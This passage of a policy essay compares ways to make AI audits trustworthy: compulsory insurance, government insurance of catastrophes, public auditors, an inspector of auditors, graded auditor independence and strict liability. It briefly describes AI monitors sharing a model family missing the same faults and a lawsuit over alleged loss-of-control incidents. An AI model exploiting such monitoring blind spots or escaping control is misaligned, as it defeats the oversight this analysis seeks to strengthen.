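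AI Frontiers argues for compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers that developers choose. An auditor that understates a risk keeps its fee, but an insurer that understates it charges too little and has to pay the claims. Suppose a $1 million audit leads a developer to take precautions that cut its expected claims from $10 million to $6 million. An insurer that has already set the year's premium would gain $3 million by paying for the audit.

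Insurers can also have a reason to support safety measures that no single client would buy. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood takes that benefit into account, although the owner ignores it. An insurer with several AI developers as clients might similarly pay for research that makes all their models safer.

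However, an insurer can also refuse to cover a risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify clients' security. Cyber insurers did little to reduce the risk, although they learned to price it.

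### Losses too large or too rare to insure

Catastrophes are the hardest case for insurance. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $500 million of expected harm. But if the developer can pay at most $20 billion in damages, the precaution saves the developer only $100 million, so the developer won't buy it. An insurer whose policy is limited to $20 billion would save the same $100 million, so it has no reason to insist on the precaution.

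Because catastrophes are rare, it is also hard to learn whether a risk assessment was right. If five developers each run a 1% risk every year, there is a 61% chance of a decade without a catastrophe. If each runs a 0.1% risk, the chance is 95%. An insurer would therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about which estimate was correct. A careless insurer could collect premiums throughout that time, pay out the profits to its shareholders, and go bankrupt after the first disaster.

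Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the disasters that private insurers may not cover. Developers of models above a computing-power threshold would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. In the example, a government that bore the full $100 billion loss could charge the developer $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the developer would take the precaution. But the government would need an auditor to check whether the developer had done so.

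Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute is much easier to measure than safety. But if the fee depended on nothing else, careful and careless developers would pay the same for equally large training runs, so the fee would discourage large runs but not carelessness.

A post on a University of Oxford (2025) law blog suggests making developers share responsibility for one another's catastrophes. Suppose the company at fault and four rivals each pay $20 billion. The $300 million precaution then saves each company $100 million on average, or $500 million in total, so the five would gain by sharing its cost even though none would pay for it alone. They would also have a reason to inspect one another, although few companies would willingly show a competitor how their models work.

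None of these arrangements helps with a disaster so severe that no court or insurer is left to make anybody pay. Governments would have to require precautions against losses on that scale in advance. The case for insurance is much stronger for ordinary AI failures, because they happen often enough for insurers to count them and the losses are small enough to compensate.

### Government staff for the most sensitive tests

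A government tester has no client to lose and no consulting work to sell. Stein and colleagues compared nine industries and concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in tests that concern severe risks and need deep access to a model. Private auditors could review company governance, security and simpler test results under public supervision.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of auditing staff. They scaled staff numbers from other industries to the US generative AI market, worth $25 billion in 2024. The estimates range from 100–200 people, based on medical devices, to 1,250–2,000, based on cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The nuclear figure is scaled up from a team of 40, so these estimates are useful mainly as a warning that a dozen officials would not be enough.

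Most of these people would have to be technical specialists, whom AI companies can pay far more than governments do. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector can compete for them. Britain's AI Security Institute is some evidence that it can. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, the institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million in yearly funding, which made it larger than METR or Apollo. Stein and colleagues also suggest charging the industry fees and keeping a pool of approved outside experts for busy periods.

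Their evidence shows who does the auditing in each industry, but they did not measure how well any of the systems work. By their count, the American aviation regulator has about 1,800 people in auditing roles, yet it failed to prevent the 737 MAX disasters. Hadfield and Clark blame underfunded supervision and too much reliance on Boeing to certify its own systems. An AI agency could depend on developers in the same way if it lacked the staff to check their claims.

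A public body might be able to hand some of this work to private auditors once it has learned enough to set clear standards. Stein and colleagues found that officials in several of the industries, including aviation and medical products, wrote clearer standards as they learned from continued access to companies' information.

### An inspector for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected the auditors of American companies since the Enron scandal. It would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and fine them or revoke their credentials. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, but the non-profit could pay its staff more than government salaries. Careless or dishonest auditors would be more likely to be caught and would have more to lose.

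One proposed method is a form of back-check, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access. Revoking an auditor's credentials will be harder while so few firms can do the work.

Some proposals would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and would set waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Rules on owning shares are harder to write. Many of the best-qualified auditors used to work for developers and may hold shares in a private company that they can't sell quickly. Other auditors may own part of a developer through an index fund. A complete ban on owning shares would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best, so it might be better to keep former employees away from their old company's audit until they have sold their shares.

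Limits on selling other services would deal with the conflict that Arthur Andersen had at Enron. But an audit firm with no other business depends more on each client. Auditors should probably be allowed to sell other services, but not to the companies they audit.

Passing the necessary laws would take time. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on audit quality. These could show, for example, whether two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Bad reviews might embarrass an auditor, but a developer could also use them to find a lenient auditor.

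The evidence for checking auditors' work is better than for most of the proposals. The Gujarat trial included back-checks, and studies of company audits found improvements after inspections began, although those studies were not experiments.

### Degrees of independence

Professional rules usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. For audits of AI agents, Ghanem and Al-Bander's *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions.

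| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access |
| Does the auditor rely on the same technology? | It uses the same model family, tools and safeguards | It shares no AI components with the system under audit |
| Could someone have altered the evidence? | The agent wrote the account itself | Even the provider could not have fabricated the records undetected |

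An outside firm that the company hires and pays gets a 2 on the first question. METR's work at Anthropic falls between 2 and 3, because Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appointed an auditor that used the developer's own model to read the developer's unverified logs, the audit would get a 0. The model might miss the same problems when checking the logs as it did when creating them, so having the regulator appoint the auditor would not help much.

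Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with an agent that checks invoices. In their model, an outside firm with different technology and secure evidence finds and reports at least 77% of each type of fault that the agent missed, and the figure rises to 86% if a regulator appoints the firm. If the firm instead uses the same family of AI models as the agent, the figure falls to 9% for three of the four types. In this model, the firm's technology matters much more than who pays it, but that result depends entirely on probabilities they assumed rather than measurements of real audits.

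Published grades would make it harder for a company to describe a weak arrangement as "independent". They would not measure whether the auditor asked the right questions, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a high grade on a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a developer a reason to be safe even if its auditor misses every problem. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. If it always had to pay in full, it would choose the socially best level of safety, and the regulator would not have to know what that level is.

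Under negligence law, by contrast, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so reasonable care can become another minimum that developers aim for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that current American law is too weak for AI, because victims generally have to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, and a new technology has few such precautions.

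*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. It points out that American courts ask what is reasonable, not merely what is common, so voluntary standards such as the US government's AI risk framework may carry legal weight. Developers may therefore be liable even if all their rivals do equally little. But a victim would still have to persuade a court that the usual practice was unreasonable.

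California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, over an alleged loss of control in 80 incidents, is a current test of suing an AI developer without waiting for an auditor to fail it. It is too early to know whether the suit will succeed, and because a government brought it, it may be a poor guide to how ordinary victims would fare.

Like insurance, liability does little to deter harms that exceed the developer's assets, that victims cannot trace to a particular model, or that come long after the managers responsible have left. Some IVO proposals would weaken it further. The version by Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, as *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains. If the verifier were lenient, the developer would face neither a serious check beforehand nor such lawsuits afterwards.

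### Why a different paymaster can't fix a low floor

Suppose the precautions worth taking would prevent 90% of the expected harm from AI, but the legal minimum would prevent only 40%. Suppose also that auditors are lenient, so half of developers meet the minimum and the rest do nothing. The rules would then prevent 20% of the harm.

If a common fund made every auditor honest and every developer complied, the rules would prevent 40%. That would double the benefit, but changing how auditors are paid could not increase it further, because auditors would already be reporting accurately that everyone met the minimum. If the government instead raised the minimum to 90% and kept the lenient auditors, the rules would prevent at most 45%, and probably less, since a stricter rule gives developers more reason to cheat. With both reforms, the rules would prevent 90%.

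Some of the proposals would change the minimum that developers or auditors have to meet. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, elected governments would set the outcomes, so a developer could not pass by weakening its own safety framework. A writer from Fathom makes a similar point in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, describing verification as a crash test of the product instead of a check on whether the company kept its word. But either approach could fail if the government set undemanding outcomes. The inspector that Brundage and colleagues propose would set a minimum for auditors, which might have prevented an audit as thin as PIP's, but it would not decide how safe a model has to be.

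| Proposal | Weak effort by auditors | False passes | Floor set too low | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed verifiers | Helps if the government quickly spots poor work | May get worse, because developers choose the verifier | Helps if the government sets a demanding outcome | Analogy; a related model |
| Common fund that assigns auditors | Little effect without checks on the work | Helps | No effect | Trial in another industry, as part of a package |
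| Compulsory insurance | Helps for common, affordable losses | Helps for the same losses | Helps if insurers demand more than the law does | Analogy |
| Public auditors | Depends on staff and budget | Helps, unless there is political pressure | Helps only if they can also set the standard | Analogy with nine industries |
| Inspector for the auditors | Helps | Helps | Raises the auditor's minimum, not the developer's | Trial of back-checks, as part of a package; studies of company audits |
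| Graded independence | Little direct effect | Helps readers discount doubtful audits | No effect | Model with assumed numbers |
| Strict liability for harm | No direct effect | Makes a false pass less valuable to the developer | Helps, because there is no pass mark | Model |
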